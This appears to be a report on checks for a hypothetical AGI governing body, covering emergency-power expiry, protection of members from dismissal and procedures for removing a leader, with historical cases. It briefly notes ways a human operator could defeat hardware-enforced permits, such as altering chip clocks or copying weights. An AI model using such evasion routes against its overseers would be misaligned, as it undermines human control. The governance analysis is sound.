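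*Trust the Process* (Manne and Weinberger, 2020) counts 57 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act from Jimmy Carter's presidency onwards. Of these, 34 were still active, including Carter's first, from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. Most emergencies support economic sanctions, so their number alone does not show that presidents were abusing them. But Congress was supposed to meet every six months to consider whether each one should continue, and according to the paper it had never done so. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes a fast-track procedure that lets a simple majority force a final vote on ending an emergency, though the president can still veto the resolution.

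After the Chadha case, the president kept the emergency power even though Congress had lost its means of controlling it, because Congress had not made one depend on the other. An AGI charter could avoid this outcome by stating that if a court strikes down the members' right to end an emergency, the chair's right to declare one also lapses.

### England's Mutiny Acts

England's parliament used an expiry date more successfully after the revolution of 1688, which replaced King James II with William III and Mary II. James had kept a large army in peacetime, and Parliament declared that no monarch could do so again without its consent. In March 1689 soldiers loyal to James mutinied at Ipswich. Parliament responded with the first Mutiny Act, which let courts-martial punish mutiny and desertion with death but was set to expire after about seven months.

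Parliament passed a new act almost every year for the next 190 years. If it had let one lapse, officers would have lost their legal authority to punish deserters under military law. An officer who kept holding courts-martial could have faced a lawsuit or a prosecution for murder. Expiry would therefore have changed what thousands of officers and soldiers could safely do, and the king could not have undone this by announcing that the emergency continued.

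The monarch also needed a disciplined army in ordinary years, so ministers had to keep returning to Parliament even when nothing had gone wrong. This is the main difference from El Salvador's 30-day limit, which applied to extra powers. Bukele could try to keep using those powers after the legislature refused to renew them in 2020, and the courts had to stop him. The king, by contrast, lost part of what held his army together when Parliament withheld a Mutiny Act.

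Parliament declined to renew the Mutiny Act in 1698, after a long war with France, and did not pass another until 1702, shortly before the next war. In the meantime it forced William III to cut the army in England to 7,000 men and send home his Dutch guards. He was so angry that he considered giving up the throne, but he complied. Parliament's control over taxes probably mattered at least as much as the lapse of the act, because he could not have paid a larger army for long.

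Parliament could not easily threaten to let army discipline lapse when the country needed the army. Early in 1784 an opposition majority in the House of Commons wanted to force out the prime minister, William Pitt, and could have refused to renew the Mutiny Act, which authorised that discipline. They knew voters might blame them for the consequences. Their majority fell to a single vote on 8 March, and they let the act pass the next day. Pitt then called an election and won.

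The acts worked under two conditions that were absent in the failed cases. The king could not choose most members of the House of Commons, although he could influence many of them with jobs and pensions, and he needed the powers Parliament was renewing. Neither condition would have been enough alone. Hitler needed the Enabling Act less and less as he gained control of the state, but even if he had still needed it, the legislature of 1937 would have renewed it.

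### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), the best-known statistical study of emergencies and democratic decline, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, a democracy with a 2 per cent chance of starting to erode in a normal year would have a 3.5 per cent chance in a year under a state of emergency.

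In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney explain how they identified 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They used ratings from V-Dem, a research institute that surveys more than 3,000 country experts. They then matched the cases with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for differences such as economic development and inequality. Of the democracies that declined substantially during an emergency, 86 per cent eventually collapsed.

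These results do not show that emergencies cause the decline. A coup attempt or a wave of terrorism could both lead to an emergency and damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to make that easier. The experts may also have rated a country lower partly because it declared an emergency. The study's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), compares emergencies to a fever, a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse. That edition estimated the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of countries and years, so the exact size seems to depend on choices in the analysis.

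The study supports caution about emergency powers in general but gives no direct evidence for expiry dates. Such evidence would require comparing similar emergencies under different renewal rules. This comparison would be difficult because a leader who expects to control the legislature has little reason to resist a rule that requires it to vote on renewal.

### Emergency powers on an AGI body

Ackerman discusses two legal scholars, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, who would leave emergency powers out of the law altogether. They suggest that officials facing a disaster should openly break the law, then ask the public to forgive them. This at least avoids creating legal precedents that outlast the crisis. Ackerman replies that officials who get used to breaking the law may not stop.

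A body that splits its keys has another reason to write an emergency procedure in advance. If the machines accept only instructions that six members have approved, a chair acting alone cannot break the law even for a good purpose. Without a quicker route, the body might be unable to shut down a dangerous system while four members were asleep or out of reach. But a chair with bad intentions could also use any quicker route.

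The safest compromise is to let the chair act alone only to stop or delay work, and for no more than three days. The chair could pause training, disconnect a model from outside networks or delay a release. Training a new model, releasing one or giving it access to weapons would still take six votes. Even this limited power could do harm, since a chair could switch off systems that a rival government relies on, or lock out members who criticize the chair and call it a security measure. The chair should therefore not be able to use the emergency power to cut off members' access to meetings, test results or their own key shares.

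Ackerman's schedule takes roughly six months to reach its highest threshold, which may be far too long if AI systems improve from week to week. A nine-member body with a threshold of six could require six votes to extend an emergency from day 4 to day 17, seven for the next two weeks, and eight from day 32. Two members could then end an emergency that the other seven considered necessary, whether out of courage or because they were working for whoever caused it. Since the chair can do little except stop things, ending an emergency too early would mostly restore the normal rules, but it could also restart a system that was still dangerous. A pause on a particular system should therefore continue until six members vote to restart it, even after the chair's other emergency powers have ended.

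Ackerman recommends oversight committees run by the opposition, but the body, unlike a legislature, might have no organized opposition. Members who voted against the last renewal could choose the investigators. If nobody did, the body could choose them by lot. The investigators would need the machines' own logs rather than a summary from the chair's staff.

### Authorizations that run out

Ordinary permissions could also have expiry dates, as the Mutiny Acts did. In Forethought's plan, members have nothing left to withhold once they have unlocked the weights. If permits expired, members could withhold renewal. Six members would sign a digital permit naming the model, the machines, the permitted use and the last valid day. The chips would check the signature and the date, and stop the model if no new permit had arrived in time.

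The person running the project would then need the other members every month, as the king needed Parliament every year. This is much stronger than the deadline for negotiating new terms in Forethought's draft treaty, because that deadline leaves the existing powers in place if the talks fail. The monthly deadline still relies on hardware that the operator cannot alter. Anyone who could change the chips' clocks, disable the check, or copy the weights to other machines could ignore it.

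The members might also be afraid to let a permit expire. If hospitals, banks and power grids depended on the model, a lapse could do more harm than the abuse they wanted to stop, and the chair would know it. The opposition faced a similar difficulty with the army in 1784. Separate permits would help, because members could refuse to renew a military use or a training run while leaving hospital services alone. The body could also reduce a model's computing power in stages instead of stopping it at once. Neither measure would give the members much leverage if the dangerous use was also the one everybody depended on.

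### Acts that outlast the emergency

An expiry date ends a power but does not undo what someone has done with it. Suppose an emergency power causes harm h per day for T days, and the leader also uses it for one permanent act with a cost of L. The total harm is

hT + L

A sunset clause shortens the time emergency powers last, but it doesn't limit the harm someone could do with them while they are in force. With AGI that harm could be very large, so even an emergency that ends on time may be a disaster.

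El Salvador's state of exception could have effects that last after it ends, though a later decision could still reverse them. In Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026), the criminologist Misael Rivas explains that detainees would not automatically go free if the state of exception ended. Their cases would continue through the courts.

In India, an emergency helped the national government permanently change who held power. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. The state was under direct rule from Delhi and had no sitting assembly, so India's parliament acted in its place. Voters elected a new assembly in 2024, but the autonomy did not return.

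No vote could reverse some actions taken within an AGI body. Once the chair has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. A military service that has received a copy may refuse to delete it, and if the logs are destroyed, members may never learn what the chair did. Changing the values trained into a model could be just as serious if that model then helped to train the next one.

The charter should therefore list the acts that require at least the usual six votes even in an emergency: publishing or transferring weights, deleting records, retraining a model's values, adding seats and changing the voting rules. If the chair believes a model is too dangerous to keep, the body could first disconnect it and store one encrypted copy under the split key. This leaves some risk of theft, but it gives the members time to decide whether destroying the model is necessary.

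These limits need to be built into the technical controls as well as written into the charter, because a court or later inquiry might punish a chair who released the weights illegally, but that would not restore anyone's control over them. A short expiry may be enough for reversible acts, but the other members must consent before any irreversible one.

### Grade: mixed for expiry dates, unproven for escalating majorities

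Expiry dates have a mixed record. They restrained English monarchs who needed the power and could not choose who renewed it. They failed in Germany and El Salvador once the leader's party controlled the legislature, and they have done little in the United States, where the president can renew the power alone. Escalating majorities are unproven, because South Africa has adopted only a mild version and did not use it in the most obvious test case. An AGI body should adopt both and limit each emergency period to days or weeks.

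## Protecting members from dismissal

A chair who cannot win six votes to renew an emergency power may be able to dismiss the members who refuse. Members whom the chair can dismiss at will keep their keys only as long as the chair allows. For-cause protection makes the keys more secure, because a vote the chair dislikes is not a permitted ground for dismissal.

The threat of dismissal works even if the leader never carries it out. Suppose a member gains v from voting as they think right, would lose L if dismissed, and expects a refusal to lead to dismissal with probability p. The member refuses only if

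v > pL

If a member has a 90 per cent chance of being dismissed for dissenting, the issue has to matter to them almost as much as their post for them to dissent. If protection lowers that chance to 10 per cent, the issue needs to matter only a tenth as much as the post. A single well-publicized dismissal can raise the chance for every remaining member.

### The parts of a protection

The dispute over Lisa Cook's seat at the Federal Reserve shows what a protection against dismissal needs. In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. President Trump demanded her resignation within half an hour and sent her a letter of dismissal five days later. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to leave her in office while she challenges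 the dismissal.

The Federal Reserve Act allows removal only "for cause" and does not define the term. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, while Cook wanted a short list of grounds such as neglect and malfeasance. The Court rejected both readings and set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. It reasoned that without such a threshold, any past mistake could serve as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. A leader with access to government records would probably find a mistake somewhere. If each of eight colleagues has a 30 per cent chance of having filled in some past form wrongly, the chance that at least one of them did is 94 per cent.

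Members also need to hear the charge and answer it before they lose the post. The Court required an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, though it thought an exchange of documents could be enough. It rejected the government's claim that Trump had given Cook her chance to respond when he posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" on social media with a link to a news article.

Apart from impeachment by Congress, only the president can remove a Federal Reserve governor, so a president who wants to dismiss a governor also judges whether there is cause. President William Howard Taft once convened a committee of inquiry to determine whether he had cause to dismiss two members of a customs board. An AGI charter could require such a committee and let the other appointers choose its members.

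A court or some other outsider must be able to review a member's dismissal. Chile's junta had written grounds for removing a member, but nobody enforced them when three commanders pushed out General Leigh. In Cook's case, the government argued that the president's own view of what counted as cause was final. The Court replied that this would in effect turn the protection into employment at will.

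Who holds the seat during the lawsuit also matters. The government wanted courts only to award back pay at the end, but the Court let Cook keep working. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) recounts how the Court kept a labour board member, Gwynne Wilcox, out of office during her case, because it thought that letting a dismissed official keep using executive power would probably do more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out. Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spent most of her 15-month case out of office. An AGI body that voted once a month could take 15 decisions in that time, and a member who eventually won could not go back and vote on them.

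### Why the Federal Trade Commission lost its protection

On the same day that Cook won, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress cannot protect members of the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal at will. The law had let the president remove the five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the last two Democrats on the commission. He alleged no misconduct and told them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The commission had two members left when the Court ruled.

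The FTC's protection had stood since 1935, when the Court decided *Humphrey's Executor*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving a cause. The Court ruled unanimously that the president could not do so, because the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. It added that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Humphrey had died before the ruling, so his heirs received his back pay, but it was too late to reinstate him.

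Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion in Slaughter's case, which overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. He reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to one president, that officials who use that power act as the president's assistants, and that the president cannot answer for them without being able to dismiss them. He relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress accepted that presidents could remove department heads. He classed the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases itself and sue companies as executive.

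Part of Roberts's argument applies to multi-key bodies in general. In the 1780s most American states had governors who could act only with a council's consent. The constitution's drafters rejected that model because they thought it slow and because, as Alexander Hamilton argued, voters could not tell which member to blame. Roberts adds that officials who do not depend on the president tend to depend on Congress instead. These are real drawbacks of government by committee. But his remedy is a president whom voters can replace, which helps little if a president might use AGI to escape accountability to voters.

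Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the constitution does not mention removal. She argued that this left the matter to Congress and the president, who have together created protected commissions for about 140 years. She also objected that the majority made exceptions without defining them, and ABA Journal quotes her prediction that "chaos will follow".

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but gave a warning relevant to any AGI board. Congress may have given agencies such wide powers only because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers too. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but not pressure from several at once. Congress could grant the powers by a simple majority but would probably need a veto-proof majority to take them back.

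Gorsuch also mentions that the laws creating the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no formal protection from removal, and that this had seldom affected their independence in practice. Custom therefore provided some of the protection that people credited to the written rule, but it failed against a president who was willing to ignore it.

### How much the Cook ruling settled

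Lawyers and commentators disagree about how far the Cook ruling goes. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports a much broader ruling that the Federal Reserve belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power and may therefore have members who are protected from dismissal.

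Both readings have some support. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, decided the application on the ground that Cook had received no proper notice or hearing. But he also responded to Justice Clarence Thomas, who considered the protection unconstitutional, by writing that it was consistent with the Constitution. He argued mainly from history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that were largely free of presidential control, and he sees the Federal Reserve as their successor.

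If the Court exempts a whole class of non-executive bodies, an AGI board's lawyers could try to show that the board belongs to that class. If the exemption depends on history, they would need to point to a similar body from the founding era, and AI regulation has none.

Even the Federal Reserve's protection is less secure than it looks. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The government had not asked the Court to strike the protection down, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the question fell outside the case and deserved more than a few paragraphs. The Court also did not decide whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would justify dismissing Cook. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* concludes that Trump could try again to remove a governor.

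### An American AGI board

If Congress created an expert board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, for-cause protection for its members would probably fail. The board would apply an act of Congress by approving or stopping work on AI. This would closely resemble what the FTC does if private companies did the work, and if government staff did it, the board would be giving orders inside the president's branch. The limits on removing members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models, are now doubtful for the same reason.

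Appointing people who are secure in other jobs would not protect them from dismissal from the board. In the 1790s the chief justice sat on two government boards, which Slaughter's lawyers offered as early examples of independent agencies. Roberts replied that the president could have removed the chief justice from the boards without removing him as a judge. By the same logic, a president could take an AGI key from a judge or a Federal Reserve governor.

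Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. A protected inspectorate could visit data centres, read test results and report its findings to Congress. It could not hold a key, because the power to block training or release would probably count as executive.

A board may also keep its powers after its members lose their protection from dismissal, because the U.S. Supreme Court has usually left the rest of a law in place when it has struck down a limit on removal. A law that gives independent experts power over AGI could therefore end up giving that power to the president. Congress could write the law so that authority to train and release the systems lapses if the protection does, as with the chair's emergency powers. Ending the board's veto instead would be worse, because the project would then continue without any check.

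### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options that the ruling appears to leave open. Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority. It could require the Senate's consent for appointments. It could also withdraw powers from an agency or divide them among several.

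A president can test all of these protections by leaving seats empty. Suppose five of a board's nine members support the president, who dismisses the other four and nominates no replacements.

| Rule for approving a release | What the five supporters can do | What the president needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of members in office | Approve it | Nothing |
| Two-thirds of members in office | Approve it | Nothing |
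| Quorum of six, then a majority | Nothing | Any sixth member who attends |
| Six votes, counting all nine seats | Nothing | A sixth supporter |
| Act of Congress for each release | Nothing | Both houses of Congress |

A supermajority of members in office gives no protection here, because dismissals shrink the number of votes required. A quorum is better, but a sixth member who opposes the release can make it possible just by attending. Counting all nine seats works best, and it leaves the president one confirmation short.

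The outcome then depends on whether the Senate confirms a sixth supporter. Senators can refuse, but they cannot reinstate the dismissed members or make the president nominate anyone. A Senate controlled by the president's party might confirm the nominee within weeks. The law would also have to forbid temporary members, since the president could otherwise appoint them without the Senate.

Dividing powers among agencies achieves little if the president can dismiss the people who run all of them. Congress can protect against this better by withholding power. If each new training run or release needed its own act of Congress, the president would gain nothing from empty seats on a board. Congress would have to impose this requirement at the start because, as Gorsuch describes, powers are difficult to take back. Passing an act each time would be very slow, and most members of Congress know little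 about AI safety.

Quorums have a serious drawback when the board's job is to stop something. Trump's dismissal of Wilcox in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board with two of its five members, one too few to decide cases, for most of the year. A president who disliked an AI safety board could disable it in the same way. Quorums and supermajorities protect a board's veto only if work requires the board's approval. If work may go ahead unless the board objects, a developer can continue whenever the board has too few members to act. An AGI law should therefore forbid work the board has not approved, and let the remaining members halt dangerous work without a quorum.

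The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make it hard for an agency to act quickly or at all. Delay may be tolerable for a body that mainly approves or rejects new systems. But the same rules could stop the board from approving an urgent repair to a released model, so the law should exempt repairs that give the model no new abilities or access.

### Recall by a government

The American ruling would not affect the job security of delegates from other countries, whose own governments can usually recall them at will. The American president could quickly replace the American delegate but could not dismiss the Dutch or Japanese one. The American government might still persuade another government to replace its delegate with someone easier to work with.

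Recall at will is suitable for delegates who speak for governments, but not for officials who run the organization for all its members, such as a director-general, the head of inspections or the custodian of the key shares. If the largest member can get these officials dismissed, it has influence beyond its own vote.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2000, member states unanimously reappointed him for a term running until 2005. Early in 2002, the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani believed the US objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the US was considering war. The US, which paid about 22 per cent of the organization's budget, threatened to withhold its contribution.

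In April 2002 the member states voted to dismiss Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so it passed with 87 per cent, although only 49 per cent of the states taking part had voted for it. Bustani would have kept his post if the rule had required two-thirds of all the states present.

Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. The judges held that if member states could end a director-general's fixed term at will, the post would be open to political pressure. They awarded him his lost salary and 50,000 euros in damages. By then the US had invaded Iraq, and his successor had been in office for about a year.

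Bustani's legal protection won him compensation but did not keep him in his job. An AGI body would need a tribunal that could suspend a dismissal within days. The body should also decide in advance who runs the office in the meantime, because a leader who can install a friendly deputy gains much of what a dismissal would achieve.

### Central bank governors

Central banks provide the best evidence on early dismissal, since many governments have promised central bank governors secure terms and then wanted lower interest rates. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely linked to how often the governor changed,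 and was higher where changes were frequent.

The comparison suggests that outsiders can learn little from a written protection where governments can ignore it. It does not show that dismissals caused the inflation. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan later studied 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made governors more likely to lose their jobs. Some of the dismissed governors may also have been bad at their jobs.

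Turkey is a clearer case of political control. In 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed by decree the central bank governor's guaranteed five-year term. He then dismissed three governors in less than two years, the last two days after the bank raised interest rates. The next governor cut rates while prices were rising quickly, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022, though higher world energy prices also contributed.

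Other leaders have found ways around a protection without abolishing it. Nigerian law required the support of two-thirds of the Senate to remove the central bank governor. In February 2014 President Goodluck Jonathan suspended the governor, Lamido Sanusi, who had said that billions of dollars in oil revenue were missing. Sanusi's term ended that June, before he could return. In Argentina, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner dismissed the central bank's president, Martín Redrado, in January 2010 after he refused to hand over reserves to pay debts. A judge quickly reinstated him, but police later kept him out of the building, and he resigned before the end of the month.

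A court outside the government's control gave Latvia's central bank governor better protection. The governors of euro-area central banks sit on the European Central Bank's council, and their governments may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred the governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties. The European Union's Court of Justice cancelled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence, and he returned to work for the last months of his term.

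In 2023, a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of taking bribes. His case shows why members of an AGI body cannot be completely secure in their posts. A key-holder might sell secrets or work for a foreign government, and the evidence might take months to assemble. An outside panel could suspend a member for 30 days and extend the suspension once if it found strong evidence. The number of votes needed to approve anything should stay the same during the suspension, so that nobody could push a decision through by having a member suspended.

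### Grade: mixed

For-cause protection has a mixed record. It has kept Cook in office against a determined president and returned Rimšēvičs to his post, because courts enforced it before their terms ended. Humphrey and Bustani won their cases too late, and Sanusi's suspension bypassed the rule. Quorums and supermajorities are unproven substitutes because they have not been tested against a president trying to take over a body with power comparable to AGI. An international body should give its senior officials for-cause protection and keep them in their posts until an outside tribunal has ruled. An American board probably cannot have this protection, so Congress should require the board to count votes against the full number of seats and treat an empty seat as a refusal.

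## Procedures for removing the leader

For-cause protection stops a chair from dismissing colleagues, but the colleagues also need a separate procedure for dismissing the chair that works even while the chair is trying to stop it.

### What the procedure needs

Members must be able to call a meeting without the chair. Britain's Conservative Party adopted a version of this rule in 1998. If 15 per cent of its members of parliament wrote letters asking for a vote of confidence in the leader, the head of their backbench committee had to hold one by secret ballot. Only he knew who had written and how many letters he had. The first person to write therefore risked much less than a committee member who objects aloud, which makes people more willing to go first.

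The chair should not preside over or take part in the vote, and the charter should again base the majority on all the other seats, including vacant ones.

When a leader is removed, someone must take over at once. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members, so opponents who can't agree on a replacement can't act. It succeeded in 1982, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. Its only other attempt, against Willy Brandt in 1972, fell two votes short, and it later emerged that East Germany's secret police had bribed at least one opposition member. The ballot was secret, which protects honest members from the leader but also makes it harder to identify members who sold their votes.

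Finally, the people who carry out the leader's orders must know when to stop obeying them. Most procedures leave this out.

A body can also give the decision to remove a leader to people outside the leadership. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, can recall its leaders. Twenty qualified participants sign a petition, and a separate committee then decides by a three-quarters majority. The task force picks the committee's ten voting members at random, so a leader cannot know in advance whom to win over. By contrast, the two lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, hold lifetime appointments.

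### Khrushchev survives in 1957

In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, the Soviet party's ruling committee, turned against the party's First Secretary, Nikita Khrushchev. They included the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, and Stalin's old associates Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and Georgy Malenkov. The seven said they were preventing a new dictatorship. The historian Joseph Torigian, interviewed in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), thinks the evidence shows they were right.

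*‘She Saved Him’* (Brown, 2025) reconstructs the first day, 18 June. The plotters met in the morning as government ministers, without Khrushchev. Over lunch they pressed him to call a Presidium meeting that afternoon, supposedly to discuss speeches for an anniversary in Leningrad. Two of his supporters were away, and the voting members who came were six to two against him. Bulganin had also let the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, leave for a training exercise 65 kilometres outside Moscow.

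Anastas Mikoyan, one of Khrushchev's few allies in the room, whispered his doubts to Ekaterina Furtseva, a junior member without a vote. She and another junior member, Leonid Brezhnev, got word to other allies, though accounts differ on who telephoned whom. Zhukov raced back at 120 kilometres an hour. The session broke up for evening engagements before the plotters could finish, and they ran out of time again the next day.

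The delay let Khrushchev change who would decide. The Presidium formally answered to the much larger Central Committee, but in practice, as *Anti-Party Group* explains, it chose its own leader and expected the committee to approve. Zhukov sent military planes to bring committee members to Moscow. That Friday, a group of up to 20, including KGB head Ivan Serov, got into the Presidium's meeting and demanded a full session of the committee.

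According to *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022), most of this group came from the army and the security services. Zhukov had already told the Presidium that the army would not support removing the party's leaders. One plotter, Maksim Saburov, said that officers had come that day and tanks would come the next.

When the Central Committee met, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of authorizing 38,679 executions under Stalin. A former security officer claimed that Serov had supplied the documents and destroyed others that implicated Khrushchev. The committee kept Khrushchev in office and expelled his leading opponents from the Presidium. Mikoyan later wrote that the committee would certainly have approved Khrushchev's dismissal if the Presidium had presented it as already decided.

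A leader who needs an army to survive a vote has good reason to fear its commander afterwards. Khrushchev promoted Zhukov to full membership of the Presidium, then dismissed him four months later. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Anti-Party Group* concludes that Khrushchev had come to see Zhukov as a threat.

### Khrushchev falls in 1964

The people who removed Khrushchev in October 1964 had taken part in or watched his rescue, and they avoided the earlier plotters' mistakes. Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues that Khrushchev's deputies had put up with setbacks for years and acted only because they feared he was about to end their careers.

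Brezhnev and his allies spent months sounding out members of the Central Committee. Vladimir Semichastny, who now ran the KGB, joined them, and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, agreed not to help Khrushchev. A former bodyguard warned Khrushchev's son about the plot. Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into it, then went on holiday to the Black Sea.

On 12 October Brezhnev telephoned Khrushchev and called him back to Moscow for a Presidium meeting, supposedly about agriculture. Semichastny met him at the airport the next day, having made sure the guards would take orders from the KGB. Khrushchev's colleagues criticized him over two days until he agreed to retire. On 14 October the Central Committee, whose members were already in Moscow, accepted his departure, elected Brezhnev in his place and separated the posts of party leader and premier.

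| | June 1957 | October 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the meeting | Khrushchev, at the plotters' urging | Brezhnev, while Khrushchev was away |
| Central Committee | The plotters tried to finish before it could meet | The plotters secured its support first |
| KGB | Backed Khrushchev | Backed the plotters |
| Army | Backed Khrushchev | Stood aside |
| Successor | Bulganin, whom nobody ever elected | Brezhnev, elected the same day |

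### Rules and force in the two attempts

Historians disagree about how much the rules mattered. Torigian defines strong institutions as clear rules that a third party enforces, and finds that the Soviet leadership had neither clear rules nor an enforcer. The vote count in the Presidium mattered less than which body got to decide, and the army and the KGB could choose which decision to obey. Even Khrushchev told Serov that the Presidium had the right to remove them both. Serov replied that he would not give up the KGB without a Central Committee decision.

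But Torigian also finds that the rules imposed some limits. Zhukov offered to arrest the plotters. Mikhail Suslov, another of Khrushchev's allies, asked what crime they could be accused of, and Khrushchev relied on a meeting instead.

Shih (2023), reviewing the book, agrees that force was crucial but thinks Torigian dismisses institutions too readily. The party's hierarchy limited the contest to a few people at the top. Commanders such as Zhukov had the troops to seize power but never tried, because they accepted that the party controlled the army.

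Scholars also disagree about who saved Khrushchev. Abramova, in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR*, gives Zhukov the main credit, while Brown emphasizes Furtseva's early warning. Brown also thinks the outcome was still uncertain when the Central Committee met, but Torigian believes Khrushchev had already won.

Khrushchev probably needed both the army's help and a rule that let the Central Committee claim to outrank the Presidium. The Committee would have met too late without Zhukov's planes, but flying its members in would have been of little use if it had lacked that claim. Khrushchev's victory also strengthened the rule. *Malenkov and the Anti-Party Group* credits him with establishing the Central Committee as the custodian of legitimacy, which helps to explain why the plotters of 1964 took such care to win it over.

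### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had a much clearer legal right to remove the company's leader, and still failed. In November 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled the company, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was on the board himself, as was the company's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired it. The other four directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, decided to dismiss Altman without telling him or Brockman, and announced the decision on Friday 17 November.

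The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, heard the news only minutes before the public.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion. The board had by then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the four directors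 who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The vote met the first conditions for a removal procedure. The four directors had the required majority and could act without the chair, and the target took no part. They also named a successor, Murati, but she didn't hold the company together. In a text exchange that later became evidence in court, Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

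The board's main weakness was that the people it needed could leave. It could take away Altman's title, but the staff could refuse to work and Microsoft could hire them. A board has little left to control if employees can rebuild most of the company elsewhere within weeks.

### The board's case and its critics

The directors had several complaints about Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told them that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, but the committee had approved only one. He also did not tell them that Microsoft had tested the model in India without that committee's approval. They were surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, though he said he did not profit from it.

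Witnesses gave more detail in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, RTÉ reports. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" rather than one decisive act, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She also testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

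Toner explained in a 2024 podcast that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he discovered it. Their fear was reasonable, but the secrecy also kept them from preparing the staff or Microsoft, or even drafting a convincing public explanation.

Critics considered Altman's dismissal reckless. The law firm WilmerHale investigated it for the new board and reported in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Altman rejoined the board the day it announced the findings.

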